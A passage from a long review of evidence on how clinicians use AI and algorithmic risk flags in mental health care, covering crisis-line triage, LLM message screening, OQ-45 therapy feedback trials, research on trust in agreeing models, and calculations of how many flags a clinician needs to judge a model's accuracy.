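Crisis Text Line has better labels than Cerebral for checking its risk flags. After talking with a texter, its counsellors record whether suicide came up, and by then they know far more than they could learn from one message. Unflagged texters are also waiting to talk to a counsellor, so they get a label too unless they give up first. The labels still aren't fully independent of the flag, because a counsellor who sees a texter highlighted in orange may ask more questions about suicide and so hear more about it.

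The evidence on speed is also more convincing because it compares the same measure for the same kind of person. Swaminathan and colleagues cite figures in which the median wait for high-risk texters fell from eight minutes to three. But moving some people forward in a queue moves others back, so a texter in danger whom the model misses will wait longer than if the charity had answered people in order.

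A counsellor who takes the next person in the queue follows the model automatically, and so makes no decision about reliance that could be studied. Research on how crisis lines use AI is at an early stage. *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, a plan for a review of the field, appeared only in August 2026.

### Language models that read messages for clinicians

Most recent studies of language models test how well a model reads patients' writing, without showing the results to a clinician who has to act on them. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, tested models on 125 invented journal entries. *Leveraging Large Language Models and Patient Portal Messages* simulated how much sooner a model could have detected depression in heart patients from their messages to a hospital.

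Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, avoided the labelling problem at Cerebral by having three physicians judge each message without seeing any AI prediction. The 2,000 messages came from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The physicians found a hazard in 165 messages (8.2%). The hazards involved a range of issues, including heart trouble, pregnancy, mental health and drug use.

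The researchers then tested several kinds of software, including three leading language models, alone and in combination. None was accurate enough to sort messages without a clinician. The individual tool that best balanced sensitivity and specificity reached only 59% on each.

Two arrangements caught more than 80% of the hazards, as long as clinicians reviewed every flag. One caught 86% with 729 flags per 1,000 messages, and the other caught 94% with 878. Flagging 878 of every 1,000 messages at random would have caught 88%, so the second arrangement saved clinicians very little reading. Only about 9% of its flags would have been correct, hardly more than the share of hazards among all messages.

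These results are much worse than Cerebral's, but the task was harder. Basu and colleagues excluded messages that were purely about appointments, bills or prescription refills, which are the easiest to recognise as harmless, and their software had to recognise many kinds of medical problem. It is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from blind labelling.

A common suggestion is to let software handle the easy messages and give clinicians the rest. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that two models were relatively reliable when they agreed that a patient could manage without a clinician, but not when they agreed that a clinician should see the message urgently. The paper proposes testing whether services could automatically accept the models' agreement that a patient can manage without a clinician, with audits.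 The audits would be essential because no clinician would otherwise read those messages and report misses.

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) has the best recent data on what clinicians do after a flag. In July 2026, the researchers gave a mental health chatbot called Sona to 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. After each conversation, a language model checked the transcript and alerted clinicians through Slack if it detected signs of suicidal thoughts or of imminent harm to the user or others. Reporting suicidal thoughts on a depression questionnaire also triggered an alert.

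Over about a month, 172 participants triggered 284 alerts, including 50 from conversations. Clinicians first tried to contact participants after an average of 11.5 minutes, in cases where the researchers could calculate the time. But they reached only 73 of the 172 people (42%). If Cerebral's specialists have similar trouble reaching patients, the ten minutes to a click is a poor measure of how soon a patient gets help.

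Sona's clinicians had more information than the flagged text alone, because they asked the person a standard set of questions about suicide. They completed 71 of these assessments, and 30 (42%) were negative. A negative assessment doesn't necessarily mean the flag was wrong, because the questionnaire item also covers passing thoughts of being better off dead, which a person can have without meeting the assessment's stricter criteria. Participants also knew that an honest answer could lead to a phone call, so some may have played down their thoughts.

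The software kept prompting the clinicians until they had documented an outcome for each alert, and they did so every time. As in VA's programme, they weren't supposed to set any alerts aside, so the assessments don't show whether they would have set aside a bad one.

Glasner and colleagues also tested the language model on conversations that four experts had labelled independently. It flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and only two of the 309 that contained no warning signs. But the test left out borderline conversations, which are the most likely to cause disagreement. Among Sona's users, the researchers looked for missed cases only in people who had already triggered an alert or reported suicidal thoughts, so they couldn't calculate how many disclosures the model had missed.

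Unnecessary calls didn't seem to bother the people who received them. The researchers interviewed seven participants who had triggered alerts, and several were glad of the contact even though they hadn't felt in need of help. One had only been talking about the past. If patients generally feel this way, a false alarm does little harm beyond taking up the clinician's time, which would support a low threshold. But people who disliked the idea of a call may not have picked up the phone.

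Only one assessment found a participant who was having suicidal thoughts at the time. This participant had triggered an alert at the start of the study, and clinicians had phoned, emailed and texted them without success. After a second alert 30 days later, the participant replied by text and described a concrete plan, and the clinician asked the county crisis service to check on them in person.

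## Warnings that a therapy patient is getting worse

Since the early 2000s, some therapists have received "not on track" warnings based on symptom questionnaires. These warnings can identify a patient who is slowly getting worse and hasn't mentioned it, whereas chat flags depend on the patient describing a crisis. Researchers have tested "not on track" warnings far more thoroughly than suicide risk flags, and *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* cites over 40 randomised trials.

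### How the software computes a warning

The best-studied system uses the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), which Michael Lambert and colleagues at Brigham Young University began developing in 1992. Patients rate 45 statements about the past week, such as "I feel blue", from 0 to 4. The total runs from 0 to 180, and higher scores are worse. People who aren't in treatment average about 45, and patients at outpatient clinics about 81. Measurement error wouldn't normally produce a change of 14 points, so a patient who leaves therapy at least 14 points worse than at the start counts as having deteriorated.

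Lambert, in *Presidential address*, a lecture published in 2007, explains how the software decides whom to flag:

1. Researchers took the records of 11,492 patients and sorted them by first score into 50 groups of at least 220 people.
2. For each group, they fitted a curve showing how scores usually change from session to session. Patients tend to improve quickly at first and then more slowly.
3. Above each curve they drew two limits, one that the worst-progressing 15% of patients cross and one that the worst 10% cross.
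4. The software compares each new score with the curve for patients who started at the same level. A score past the first limit produces a yellow warning, and a score past the second produces a red one. Either means that the patient is "not on track".

The first limit is usually about 14 points above the expected score. Suppose a patient starts at 80 and similar patients average 70 by the fifth session. A score of 86 would trigger a warning, although the patient is only 6 points worse than at the start. The warning therefore picks up patients who have not improved as well as those who have clearly worsened.

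Lambert puts the system's typical sensitivity at 88% and its PPV at about 20%. If 80 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, the software flags about 70 of them, along with 280 who won't. That is four false flags for every true one, a much better ratio than with suicide models, but the PPV is still only two and a half times the 8% base rate.

Most false flags are still useful. In six early trials, 20% of flagged patients whose therapists received no warning deteriorated, 22% had a good outcome, and the other 58% ended therapy about where they had started. A therapist who gets a warning can therefore be fairly sure that the patient needs something to change, even though the patient probably won't deteriorate.

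### Therapists against the algorithm

In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), Hannan and colleagues tested whether therapists need such warnings. For three weeks, 40 therapists, half trainees and half experienced professionals, predicted after every session whether the client would leave therapy worse off than at the start. They knew how the OQ-45 defined deterioration and that about 8% of clients were likely to deteriorate, but they couldn't see their clients' scores.

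The therapists made predictions about 550 clients, 40 of whom deteriorated. They predicted deterioration for three clients and were right about one. A trainee made that correct prediction, so the experienced therapists identified none of the clients who got worse.

Accounts differ on how many of the 40 patients who got worse were identified by the algorithm. The 2005 abstract reports 100% by the end of treatment and 85% by the third session. Lambert's 2007 lecture gives 77% and mentions numerous false alarms. Lambert (2015), in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*, gives 36 out of 40, or 90%. The 100% figure is close to true by definition, because a patient whose last score is 14 points worse than the first has almost certainly left the expected curve by then. The 85% figure is more useful, because a therapist could still act on a warning after the third session.

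The algorithm did far better than the therapists on any of these figures, but the comparison favoured it. The algorithm used OQ-45 scores to predict a later OQ-45 score, while the therapists had to predict the result of a questionnaire they hadn't seen. Lambert acknowledges that other outcome measures would have been desirable. He is also a partner in the company that sells the software.

The therapists' main problem seems to have been reluctance to predict a bad outcome. At an 8% rate, about 44 clients would deteriorate, but the therapists predicted this for only three. When asked whether a client was worse that day than at the start of therapy, they correctly identified 16 who were, but they didn't conclude that these clients might also end therapy worse.

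Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, checked whether therapists' notes recorded when clients got worse. Clients at a large American university counselling centre filled in the OQ-45 before each session, but no software warned the therapists, who often scored the forms only after the session. The researchers read the notes from 70 sessions at which a client's score was at least 14 points worse than at the first session. Only 15 of the notes (21%) said that the client had got worse. Two recorded an improvement, and 41 didn't mention progress.

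They then looked at 41 sessions at which the score had jumped by at least 30 points since the previous session. Even then, only 13 notes (32%) mentioned a deterioration. Some therapists probably noticed and didn't write it down, so these percentages underestimate what therapists knew. But the centre was already collecting the scores, and that alone clearly didn't make therapists pay attention to them.

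### Whether warnings help patients

In the early trials, the same therapists usually treated some patients with feedback and others without it. Patients who were on track did about equally well either way. Those who went off track did better if their therapist received a warning, and better still if the therapist also had "clinical support tools". These are a decision tree for working out what has gone wrong and a second questionnaire, which covers the patient's relationship with the therapist, motivation, social support and recent life events.

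Shimokawa and colleagues pooled the six trials from Lambert's group in *Enhancing treatment outcome of patients at risk of treatment failure*. According to Lambert, 20.1% of off-track patients deteriorated without feedback, compared with 5.5% when therapists had warnings and support tools. The share with a good outcome rose from 22.3% to 55.5%.

Lambert describes a therapist who corrected his misunderstanding of a client after a warning. The client, a student about to get married, kept asking for his opinion on wedding gowns, and he thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. Then the software marked her as off track, and the second questionnaire showed that she lacked social support. The software had no information about the wedding, but the warning made him reconsider her questions. He realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé and that she had nobody else to ask, so he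 suggested a joint session with her parents.

Later studies found smaller benefits. De Jong and colleagues list the results of eleven meta-analyses, which pool many trials, and the table shows six of them. Each effect size is the difference between the average outcomes with and without feedback, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' scores vary.

| Studies pooled | Feedback system | Effect, all patients | Effect, off-track patients |
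|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | OQ-45 | Not reported | 0.53 |
| 10 | OQ-45 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 12 | OQ-45 and PCOMS, another system | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 18 | PCOMS | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 39 | Various | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 58 | Various | 0.15 | 0.17 |

An effect of 0.15 is roughly 4 points on the OQ-45, well below the 14 points that count as reliable change for one patient. The benefit is small, but a questionnaire costs very little. Feedback also made patients somewhat less likely to drop out.

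The meta-analyses differ on whether the benefit is concentrated among off-track patients. If 30% of patients go off track, they would account for about 70% of the total benefit in the pool of ten OQ-45 studies, but about a third in the largest pool, which is roughly their share of the patients.

Patients who stay on track don't trigger warnings. If they benefit from feedback nearly as much as patients who do, much of the effect must come from something else, such as patients thinking about their symptoms before each session or having an easier way to raise them. A trial could then show that feedback works even if therapists ignored the warnings, so its result wouldn't establish whether therapists use warnings well.

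### Why the results vary

Some of the variation comes from who ran the trials and where. The system's developers ran five of the six early trials, all at the same university counselling centre. Effects are larger in American studies than elsewhere, which de Jong and colleagues suggest may reflect differences in care systems and training.

Most trials were also too small. Detecting an effect of 0.17 with the usual 80% probability would take about 1,100 off-track patients, and none of the 12 trials that Lambert lists had more than 369. Small trials produce erratic results, and those with impressive results may be easier to publish.

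Another weakness is that most trials measured success with the same questionnaire that triggered the warnings. A patient whose therapist has just asked about a bad score may give more cheerful answers the next week even if she feels no better. *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction and adaptation* notes that Cochrane, which reviews medical research, rated the evidence as low quality. An early meta-analysis found a small short-term effect but didn't show one at follow-up, according to *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry*.

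How much feedback helps also depends on the patient, and it seems to help most with mild to moderate problems. Studies of inpatients with personality disorders and of people with severe mood disorders found no benefit and sometimes signs of harm. This may be because a warning can demoralise a therapist who has already tried everything she can think of. That would help explain why support tools matter, since they give her something else to try.

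### Therapists who don't use the feedback

Even in trials, up to half of clinicians don't use the feedback to make treatment decisions, according to de Jong and colleagues. In one trial with young patients, a third of clinicians never opened a report. Another study, based on therapists' own notes, found that they brought the data into only about a fifth of sessions.

If half of therapists ignore feedback and their patients get no benefit from it, an average effect of 0.15 would mean an effect of 0.30 for patients whose therapists use it. This is only a rough guide, since therapists who read the reports may differ in other ways from those who don't.

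Some therapists distrust the warnings because they worry that the questionnaires are too simple for complicated patients, that discussing scores will damage the relationship with the patient, or that managers will use the scores to judge them. The last worry has nothing to do with accuracy, so better algorithms wouldn't remove it. Lack of time and training also make the warnings harder to use.

Overconfidence probably contributes as well. Lambert cites a survey in which therapists estimated that about 85% of their patients did well. In the same survey, 90% placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession, and none thought they were below average. A therapist this confident has little reason to open the report. When Hatfield and colleagues asked 36 American psychologists how they knew that a client had got worse, only four mentioned a rating scale.

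Not acting on a warning isn't always under-reliance. The trials mostly don't separate therapists who considered a warning and decided not to act on it from those who never opened the report. The click data for the icon at Vanderbilt has the same limitation.

One trial that de Jong and colleagues describe came closer to measuring reliance. At the first, fifth and tenth sessions, clinicians estimated each patient's chances of improving. Those who got no feedback were too optimistic throughout, and those who saw scores but no warnings had similar expectations. Clinicians who also got warnings and support tools had become less optimistic by the tenth session, so the warnings seem to have changed their minds. This is a group average, so it doesn't show whether they lowered their expectations for the right patients.

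### What a therapist can learn from the next score

Therapists have a much better chance of learning when to trust a warning than clinicians who receive suicide risk flags do, because deterioration is fairly common and the patient fills in the questionnaire again at the next session. At Lambert's typical rates, a therapist who treats 50 patients a year would get warnings about 17 or 18 of them and could watch what happened to each one. Three or four of those patients would deteriorate without a change in their care.

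The next score can still mislead the therapist, because many patients flagged at a low point would improve anyway, like the veterans at the top of VA's list. In Lambert's first five trials, patients whose therapists received no warnings had worsened by about 10 points on average when the software would have flagged them, but they finished therapy only slightly worse than they had started. Therapists will often see a patient recover whether or not they act on the warning, so those who ignore it will conclude that it was false, and those who act on it will conclude that their response worked.

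To separate the two, a clinic would have to compare many flagged patients whose therapists changed something with similar patients whose therapists didn't. A clinic could use the scores to make this comparison, but no therapist could make it from her own caseload.

Scores also go missing, and not at random. Over 7,000 clients came to the counselling centre that Hatfield and colleagues studied, but only 4,253 had the two scores needed to measure any change. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people whose depression isn't improving stop filling in questionnaires sooner than people who are getting better. Therapists may therefore be missing scores from the patients they most need to hear about.

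### Estimating symptoms from what patients say

One proposed solution is to estimate the score from the patient's own words instead of a form. Tieleman and colleagues tried this with users of Ash, the mental health chatbot whose makers had audited it for missed warning signs. They trained a language model to estimate a user's total on the PHQ-9 from their first week of conversation. The PHQ-9 is a nine-item depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and users had completed it before starting. All the researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

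For 422 users whose data the model hadn't seen, its estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.67 and were off by an average of 4 points. Earlier work on transcripts of human therapy found correlations of 0.45 or lower. The questionnaires contained mistakes, which limits how well any model could do. The researchers had a second language model compare transcripts with questionnaires, and it found contradictions in about 10% of cases.

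The model's estimates cluster towards the middle of the scale. It placed only 51 of the 127 users with severe depression in the severe range, and only one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms in the minimal range. This clustering will tend to hide people who are moving towards either end.

The study also measured how depressed each user was at a single point in time, while a warning depends on detecting change. A change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 is usually considered meaningful. If the model made unrelated errors of 4 points on two occasions, its estimate of the change between them would be off by an average of 5.6 points. The error could be smaller, because the model may misjudge the same person in the same direction each time, and those errors would cancel out. Nobody has checked this, and Tieleman and colleagues write that the model needs to be validated against changes within users before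 anyone relies on it for alerts.

*LongCounsel-8* (Li, He and Wu, 2026) tested the detection of change directly, but in simulated clients. Language models played both counsellor and client in 7,749 five-session courses of counselling. For each session, the researchers gave the client a depression score to express, using patterns of change from real people. They then tested five existing methods of estimating these scores from the transcripts.

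Every method estimated single sessions better than guesswork, but none estimated changes better than assuming that nobody had changed. That assumption is often nearly right because about half of the simulated clients were stable, but a system that relied on it would never issue a warning. More worryingly, no method detected more than 40% of the times a client crossed the usual cut-off for depression. Including earlier sessions in the input reduced the methods' average error, mainly because they then estimated smaller changes, which also made them miss more improvements.

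Models rate symptoms better when someone has asked the patient about them. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a language model rated psychiatric symptoms from structured interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia. Its ratings agreed with clinicians' about as well as human raters agree with each other. But a structured interview covers the symptoms one by one, whereas a therapy session might be entirely about other things.

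Data about the individual may also improve predictions. Funk, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Applying Natural Language Processing in Digital Health Interventions*, used older methods to predict binge eating from what people wrote in an online programme and to their coaches. The AUC was 0.57 for new users, hardly better than chance, and 0.72 for users whose earlier reports the model had learned from.

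### Applying the questionnaire evidence to text

No published study seems to have tested how real therapists respond when software infers from a transcript that a patient is getting worse. The closest is the simulator by Cenacchi and colleagues, which used programmed psychologists. Any conclusion about therapists' reliance on text-based warnings is therefore extrapolated from the questionnaire evidence.

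Some of that evidence probably carries over. Therapists would presumably be just as optimistic about their patients and just as short of time, and a warning that didn't suggest what to do might be just as demoralising.

The benefit to patients is much less certain to carry over to software that reads session transcripts. The OQ-45 can work partly by giving the therapist new information. Lambert cites research showing that clients deliberately hide negative reactions during sessions, yet some of them will admit on a form that they feel worse. A transcript contains only what the client said aloud, which the therapist has already heard. The software could still correct the therapist's over-optimistic interpretation, but it can't reveal what the client kept back. Messages sent between sessions might contain more new information.

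Therapists may also respond differently to the two kinds of warning. When a questionnaire score is bad, the therapist can look at the answers and say, "You marked that you have nobody to confide in." The patient can't easily deny having marked it. An inferred score is the software's interpretation of a conversation the therapist was part of, and she may feel that she understood it better. She might be right, but the therapists in Hannan and colleagues' experiment had also sat through the sessions, and they failed to predict most of the cases in which patients got worse.

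If a clinic replaced the questionnaire with inferred scores, its therapists would lose their best way to check the warnings. Software that scored a patient's dry humour as despair one week would probably do so again the next, and the second score would seem to confirm the first.

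## Judging an AI when outcomes are rarely known

A therapist who gets a "not on track" warning can check it against the patient's next questionnaire, but a clinician who gets a suicide risk flag usually has no comparable way to check it. She will still form an opinion of the model, because she can always see whether its flags match her own judgment, and experiments suggest that people treat such agreement as a sign of accuracy.

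### Trusting a model that agrees

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people recruited online to predict whether participants in real speed dates wanted to see their dates again. For each prediction, they read 22 facts about the two daters, such as their ages and how attractive one had found the other. They then made a guess, saw a model's prediction, and gave a final answer.

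In the first experiment, 301 people did 30 of these tasks and never learned whether they or the model had been right. The first 20 were tasks on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly gave the same answer, although that answer was wrong on six of them. Lu and Yin randomly gave each participant one of three models:

| Model | Agreed with the majority where it was right (14 tasks) | Agreed with the majority where it was wrong (6 tasks) | Model's correct predictions (20 tasks) |
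|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| Medium agreement | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Low agreement | 8 | 0 | 14 |

The last ten tasks were harder, and all three models made identical predictions on them. Participants who had used the high-agreement model were still more likely to switch to its answer than those who had used the low-agreement model, by about half a standard deviation. They followed it more even when it was wrong. They also believed it was more accurate, although it had repeated all six of the majority's confident mistakes and the low-agreement model had corrected them.

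A second experiment, with 466 people, was the same except that participants learned the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 tasks. They then relied more on the accurate models, and how often a model had agreed with them no longer made a clear difference. These participants had no professional pride at stake, so the result may not hold for clinicians.

The third experiment varied how confident people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement made people less willing to rely on the model if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt sure about. It made no clear difference if they had mostly agreed on cases they felt unsure about. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know. A neurologist who seldom asks about suicide could easily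 be in that position.

### When the clinician and the model share errors

Agreement can be a sensible guide. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that on yes-or-no questions, two people who judge independently and do better than chance will agree more often the more accurate either of them is. If a clinician is right with probability p and a model with probability q, then:

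chance of agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A clinician who is right 80% of the time would agree with a 90% accurate model in 74% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 56%. That difference is useful, but it shrinks as her accuracy falls and disappears at 50%. The emergency clinicians at Mass General Brigham, whose ratings had an AUC of 0.60, were close to that point. If they had to say which of two patients would attempt suicide, when only one would, they would agree with a perfect model about 60% of the time and with a coin toss 50% of the time.

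The formula also fails if the errors aren't independent. Suppose a clinician is right about 80 of 100 patients. One model makes the same 20 mistakes, so it always agrees with her and can't improve any of her decisions. Another model makes only ten mistakes, all on patients she gets right. It agrees with her on 70 patients, is right about the 20 she gets wrong, and is wrong about the other ten. If she judges the models by agreement, she will prefer the first one.

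Models often learn from clinicians' own decisions, so they are likely to share clinicians' errors. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists who screen patients for an online therapy clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried a model that uses questionnaire answers to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. During training, the "correct" answer for each patient was the treatment the clinic's psychologists had chosen. If those psychologists tended to put depression first when the main problem was social phobia, the model would have learned to do the same.

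The psychologists had no data on the model's validity, so they compared its suggestions with their own judgement. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", then wondered whether they might both be wrong. Another said that disagreeing with a prediction didn't make them trust the model less. Kelly and colleagues suggest that early agreement may speed up reliance and encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but the psychologists made up more than half of the clinic's screening team.

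Experiments with other clinicians suggest the same. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tested for confirmation bias by having pathology experts estimate tumour cells alone and then with an AI. The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own mistaken one, and they also became more confident. Part of the first result is almost automatic, because an expert who ignored a nearby estimate would still end up close to it, but the rise in confidence is harder to explain this way.

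Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke of physicians who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians changed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of the errors. The two reliance ratios would exclude these cases.

The worst error a clinician and an AI can both make about suicide risk is probably missing an at-risk patient who has no history and denies suicidal thoughts, because the clinician's lack of worry and the absence of a flag seem to confirm each other.

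### What changes when people learn the outcome

Nobody seems to have repeated Lu and Yin's experiment with clinicians and real risk flags. The closest follow-up with lay people gave a weaker result. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked 493 people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. They had the model agree with each participant on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. Only some participants learned what had happened to each defendant.

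Agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the model afterwards. This is compatible with Lu and Yin's first experiment, because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people felt unsure, and had told participants that the model was well calibrated. Agreement did raise people's confidence in their own predictions, but only if they never learned the outcomes. Participants were right on 45% of the hard cases, so the model's agreement was no reason to feel more confident.

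Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested AI advisers that were always right or always wrong. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for one answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

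People could recognise a bad adviser after seeing four or five outcomes, but couldn't recognise one at all without them. The formula above may explain why, since a test group had answered only 47% of the questions correctly, so participants' own knowledge was no use for checking the adviser. A chatbot that argues for its answer is also more persuasive than a notice on a screen, which Jones and colleagues confirmed by comparing conversations with bare statements of the answer. But even with bare statements, a good record brought no benefit unless people got feedback.

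### When experience produces expertise

Clinicians have years of practice, which participants in a short experiment don't. Whether practice helps depends on the kind of work, according to Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flaws in people's intuition, and Klein had studied experts whose intuition was excellent, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

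- The environment must be regular enough that there are stable links between the cues an expert can notice and what happens next. The links can be matters of probability, as in poker.
- The expert must have a chance to learn those links, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

Suicide risk partly meets the first condition. Models built from clinicians' own interview notes predict attempts fairly well, so the cues exist, but each is weak. Kahneman and Klein argue that algorithms tend to beat people in this situation because they detect weak cues and apply them consistently. They cite a review of 136 comparisons in which statistical predictions beat clinical judgement in 63 and lost in eight. Suicide attempts were among the outcomes that the statistical methods predicted much better.

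Suicide risk work fails the second condition. Kahneman and Klein write that psychotherapists may get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, but that feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A psychiatrist may therefore be very good at noticing that a patient is agitated or holding something back, but poor at predicting what the patient will do months later. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. Because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, the psychiatrist can't tell from feeling confident where their expertise ends.

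Knowing when to overrule a model is a separate skill, and even harder to learn. Clinicians need to know which kinds of flags tend to be wrong, and what they learn may stop being true when the health system installs a new model, as the US veterans' service did in 2025.

Giving her the statistics may not be enough, although it worked in Lu and Yin's second experiment. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

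### How many flags it would take

Suppose a clinician sees 60 flags a year from an AI model. She wants to know whether 1.4% of its flags are followed by suicide within a year or only 0.7%, which would make the model half as good. This is a crude question, because a twofold difference is large.

In any one year, she has a 43% chance of seeing no deaths among her flagged patients with the better model and a 66% chance with the worse one, so a year without deaths is very weak evidence of which model she has. Even after five years, there is about a one in four chance that a colleague with the worse model would have seen at least as many deaths as she had.

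The standard formula gives the number of flags needed to rule out the lower rate if the higher one is true, using a 5% two-sided test with 80% power:

n = [1.96 × √(0.007 × 0.993) + 0.84 × √(0.014 × 0.986)]² ÷ (0.014 − 0.007)² ≈ 1,400

At 60 flags a year, that takes 23 years. Ruling out the higher rate if the lower one is true takes about 31 years.

The 23-year estimate assumes that she hears about every death. If she hears about only a third, which is roughly the share of suicides that the veterans' service's own facilities report, she needs about 4,200 flags, or 70 years. The estimate also assumes that she cares only about the average flag, but to calibrate her reliance, she needs to know how often the model is right when she disagrees with it. If she disagrees with a quarter of her flags, and the same two rates apply to those, the 23 years become more than 90.

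A hospital with 24 such clinicians would collect 1,400 flags in a year. The hospital could answer the question by linking those flags to death records, but no individual clinician could answer it from memory.

### Good flags that look like false alarms

Even with more data, a clinician who helps every flagged patient couldn't tell whether a low death count meant that her help worked or that the model was less accurate. Suppose she sees 1,400 flags from the better model, and about 20 of those patients would die without help. She helps them all and prevents half of the deaths, so she counts about ten. She would expect the same count if the model were half as good and her help did nothing.

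A clinician's record may even make her good judgement look wrong. Suppose the patients whose flags she believes have a 2% risk of death, and those whose flags she dismisses have a 0.8% risk. She is right to worry more about the first group. But if her help prevents three-quarters of the deaths in that group, its death rate falls to 0.5%, and the flags she dismissed look more accurate than the ones she believed.

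When a good psychiatrist correctly predicts harm and prevents it, the prediction looks wrong. Kahneman and Klein describe the opposite case, which they take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. An early twentieth-century physician seemed to have a knack for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease and made his predictions come true. Hogarth calls settings like this "wicked" because experience in them teaches the wrong lesson.

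The size of this distortion depends on how well the help works. The evaluations of the veterans' programme found no clear fall in deaths, so the distortion may be small at present, but it would grow as care improved. The cleanest way to avoid it is to record a model's scores without showing them to anyone, as Vanderbilt did before its trial, but such a test describes care before the flags were introduced.

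A single death can also distort a clinician's view, because she will remember it far better than dozens of flags after which nothing happened. No experiment seems to have measured this with risk flags, but the weight a death deserves can be calculated. A death after a flag is twice as likely with the better model as with the worse one. An uneventful flag is only slightly more likely with the worse model, so it takes about 98 of them, or 20 months' worth, to cancel out the evidence from one death. Even so, if she began with no opinion either way, one death should leave her only 67% sure that she has the better model.

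Her actual reaction would probably be much stronger. If she had dismissed a flag, she might follow every flag for years. If the model had never flagged the patient, she might give up on it altogether. Giving up would be a mistake, because she should expect some deaths among unflagged patients even when the model works as designed.

### Learning from nearer outcomes

One reply is that clinicians can ask flagged patients about suicide instead of waiting for deaths. They get an answer within minutes, and far more patients disclose suicidal thoughts than die. The table shows how many flags a clinician would need to distinguish each rate from one half as high, on the same assumptions as before. The 20% rate for disclosure is invented, and the two rates above it in the table come from Vanderbilt's silent test and the veterans' programme.

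| What she learns about | Rate after a flag | Flags needed | Years at 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide within a year | 1.4% | 1,400 | 23 |
| Suicidal thoughts recorded within 30 days | 4.3% | 440 | 7 |
| Suicide attempt or death within 30 days | 5.2% | 370 | 6 |
| Suicidal thoughts disclosed when she asks | 20% | 86 | 1.4 |

Disclosure is the only one of these that a clinician could realistically learn from on her own. It also has some value in itself, because a patient who discloses suicidal thoughts needs help whether or not he would have made an attempt. If the purpose of a flag is to start a useful conversation, disclosure may be a fair test of the flag.

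Patient disclosure is a poor test of whether a flag predicted suicide. At Vanderbilt, the model seemed to help mainly with patients who had reported nothing to the nurse. A clinician who judged flags by disclosure would count all of these patients as false alarms. She would learn to trust flags on patients who would have told her anyway and to dismiss the flags that could have given her new information.

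Whether a patient discloses suicidal thoughts depends partly on how the clinician asks. She will probably try harder if she believes the flag, so her opinion of the model can influence the answers she then takes as confirming it. A colleague who didn't know which patients had been flagged could instead question them, along with some unflagged patients for comparison. Few clinics have staff to spare for that, and it wouldn't help with patients who deny suicidal thoughts to everyone.

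Attempts are closer to the outcome that matters, but they are also an imperfect substitute. People who die by suicide differ from those who survive an attempt, so a clinician who learned from attempts might come to trust the model most with the wrong patients. Kahneman and Klein describe a general habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. A clinician who gets quick feedback on disclosures could become very good at predicting what patients will tell her. She would have good reason to be confident in that skill, but could easily mistake it for skill at predicting who will die.

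## Whether working with AI weakens clinicians' own skill

A clinician who seldom learns what happened to her patients would also struggle to notice her own judgement getting worse. The most cited clinical evidence of deskilling comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, who have a standard measure of their performance.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

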